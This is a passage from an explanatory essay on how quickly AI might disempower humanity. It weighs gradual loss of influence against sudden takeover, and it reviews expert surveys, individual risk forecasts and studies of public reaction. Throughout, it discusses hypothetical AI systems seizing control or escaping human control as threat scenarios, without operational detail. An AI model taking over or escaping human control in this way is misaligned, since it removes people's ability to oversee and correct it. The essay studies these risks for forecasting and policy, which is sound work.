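A system that succeeds half the time is much more useful when a program can check each answer automatically, because the AI can try again after a failure. Ten independent attempts give it a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help much less with work such as designing a foreign policy or a plan to reform a school, where nobody can easily tell which answers are good. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these two kinds of work. METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may not protect people's jobs for long.

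The companies' own experience is also ambiguous. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and that its engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. But in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies petition for tools to pace AI development and warn of "a real risk" that progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results.

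Even if AI improved tenfold a year, people could lose their influence slowly, with employers, courts and armies taking ten years to hand over their work. But the institutions that would have to respond may be no faster. The European Union's AI law came into force more than three years after it was proposed. In that time, at METR's rate, the length of task AI can complete would grow nearly 2,000-fold.

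When the Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI up to 2035, only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with its development. The respondents know more about governments than about AI, which may be an advantage for this question.

A timescale of "years" therefore still fits the gradual account, but "decades" looks less likely. Faster progress also makes a sudden danger more likely to arrive before the gradual process has finished. A society could be only a fifth of the way towards depending on AI when the first system capable of a takeover appears.

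Forecasts of when that might be are extremely uncertain, even among people known for expecting it soon. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* points out that, as of January 2026, Kokotajlo's range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, with a 10 per cent chance that it would come later.

### How experts weigh the scenarios

Experts have compared the accounts with one another in very few surveys. One is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), for which Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 responses. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that each of several scenarios was responsible. These included takeover by a superintelligent system, the scenarios in both halves of Christiano's essay, war and misuse. On average,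 respondents gave no scenario close to half the probability. They disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers.

That survey is now useful mainly as history, since it came before ChatGPT. It also can't show how worried the researchers were, because someone who thought an AI catastrophe was almost impossible could have given the same answers as someone who thought it was almost certain.

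The best-known survey has the opposite limitation. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents said 5 per cent or more. Because the question combines extinction with disempowerment and doesn't cover how either would happen, a researcher who feared a sudden takeover and one who feared gradual decline could have given the same answer.

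The wording also affected the answers. Another version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, twice that for the broader question, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Most people find a danger easier to imagine once someone has described how it would happen, and this evidently applies to researchers too.

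About 15 per cent of the people invited took part. If half of these answered 5 per cent or more, they made up 7.5 per cent of everyone invited. The views of the other 85 per cent are unknown, so the true share could be anything from 7.5 to 92.5 per cent. It is probably not near either end, but the survey alone doesn't show where it is. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of "AI-doomers".

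AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses the related worry that unconcerned researchers might have started the survey and then given up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end. Even if all those who left were the least concerned, the median would still be 5 per cent. This is convincing about people who left halfway, but it doesn't cover those who never started, such as Dietterich.

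A team at University College London got a very different result when it asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3 per cent mentioned an existential threat. The response rate was about 4 per cent, and the question measures what comes to mind first. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5 per cent chance may still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account, reports that a larger group worried about control or alignment. The two surveys therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures.

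More recent surveys measure alarm better than they identify its cause. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could want this because of concern about takeover, unemployment or misuse.

Individual forecasts come with more explanation, but they can be just as hard to compare. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. He means a world in which almost everything he values is gone, even if people are not literally dead. This includes a future in which more competitive beings, even fairly interesting ones, have replaced humanity. He says his figure would fall to 5 or 10 per cent if he thought such competition was valuable in itself. Somebody who agreed with all his predictions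 but had different values could therefore give a much lower number.

Christiano's warnings concern a narrower event and a much shorter period than Duvenaud's figure, which covers both sudden and gradual loss of control, so they don't contradict it. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November he spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years. If his estimate of 10 per cent for the next year also applied to each of the following two years, the three-year risk would be about 27 per cent.

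Another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the gradual account as compatible with sudden takeover. In a January essay for Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), the co-author wrote that extinction might be more likely than not and could come quickly or gradually.

All these numbers are judgements rather than measured frequencies. We can check a weather forecaster's 70 per cent chances of rain by counting how many of those days were wet, but we have no record of civilizations that invented advanced AI to check these estimates against. Averaging more opinions doesn't solve this, because experts read the same arguments and may share the same mistakes. As an extreme example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put one of the AI Impacts questions to 241 language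 models and got an answer of about 10 per cent. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their answers are far from independent.

Duvenaud and his colleagues are trying to test long-range forecasting methods by training language models only on text written before a date such as 1930, then checking how well they predict later headlines. If a method works for the past, researchers can use it with a current model to predict the 2030s. These tests would be of limited help with an event that has no precedent, but they could show whether a forecaster can predict how wages, elections and governments change.

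### How the public responds

Sudden dangers make better stories than slow ones. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Coxon found it difficult to explain exactly how AI would end humanity. His resignation as an insider may have contributed as much to the attention as the kind of catastrophe he described.

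Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how headlines about AI affect people's concerns in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms, or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout. This supports Kasirzadeh's hope that the two concerns need not compete, at least for public attention. But the experiments compared immediate harms with catastrophe, so the findings may not apply to a slow catastrophe, which is both gradual and existential. A description of people losing their jobs and influence over twenty years might alarm readers because it feels familiar, or leave them calm because they expect someone to fix it.

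People seem to expect gradual change more readily for others than for themselves. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62 per cent of respondents thought AI would have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28 per cent expected one on their own jobs. If that pattern holds, many people could accept the gradual account as a description of society and still see no reason to act on it.

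A longer explanation of the sudden account can leave an audience very worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the median estimate afterwards was a 70 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded. But people who attend such a talk are hardly typical, and they answered just after hearing the case for alarm. The persuasion experiments found that much of the effect of a conversation can fade within months.

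The American public seems to take both dangers seriously. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. A politician could therefore win support for measures against both gradual and sudden loss of control without first settling which is more likely.
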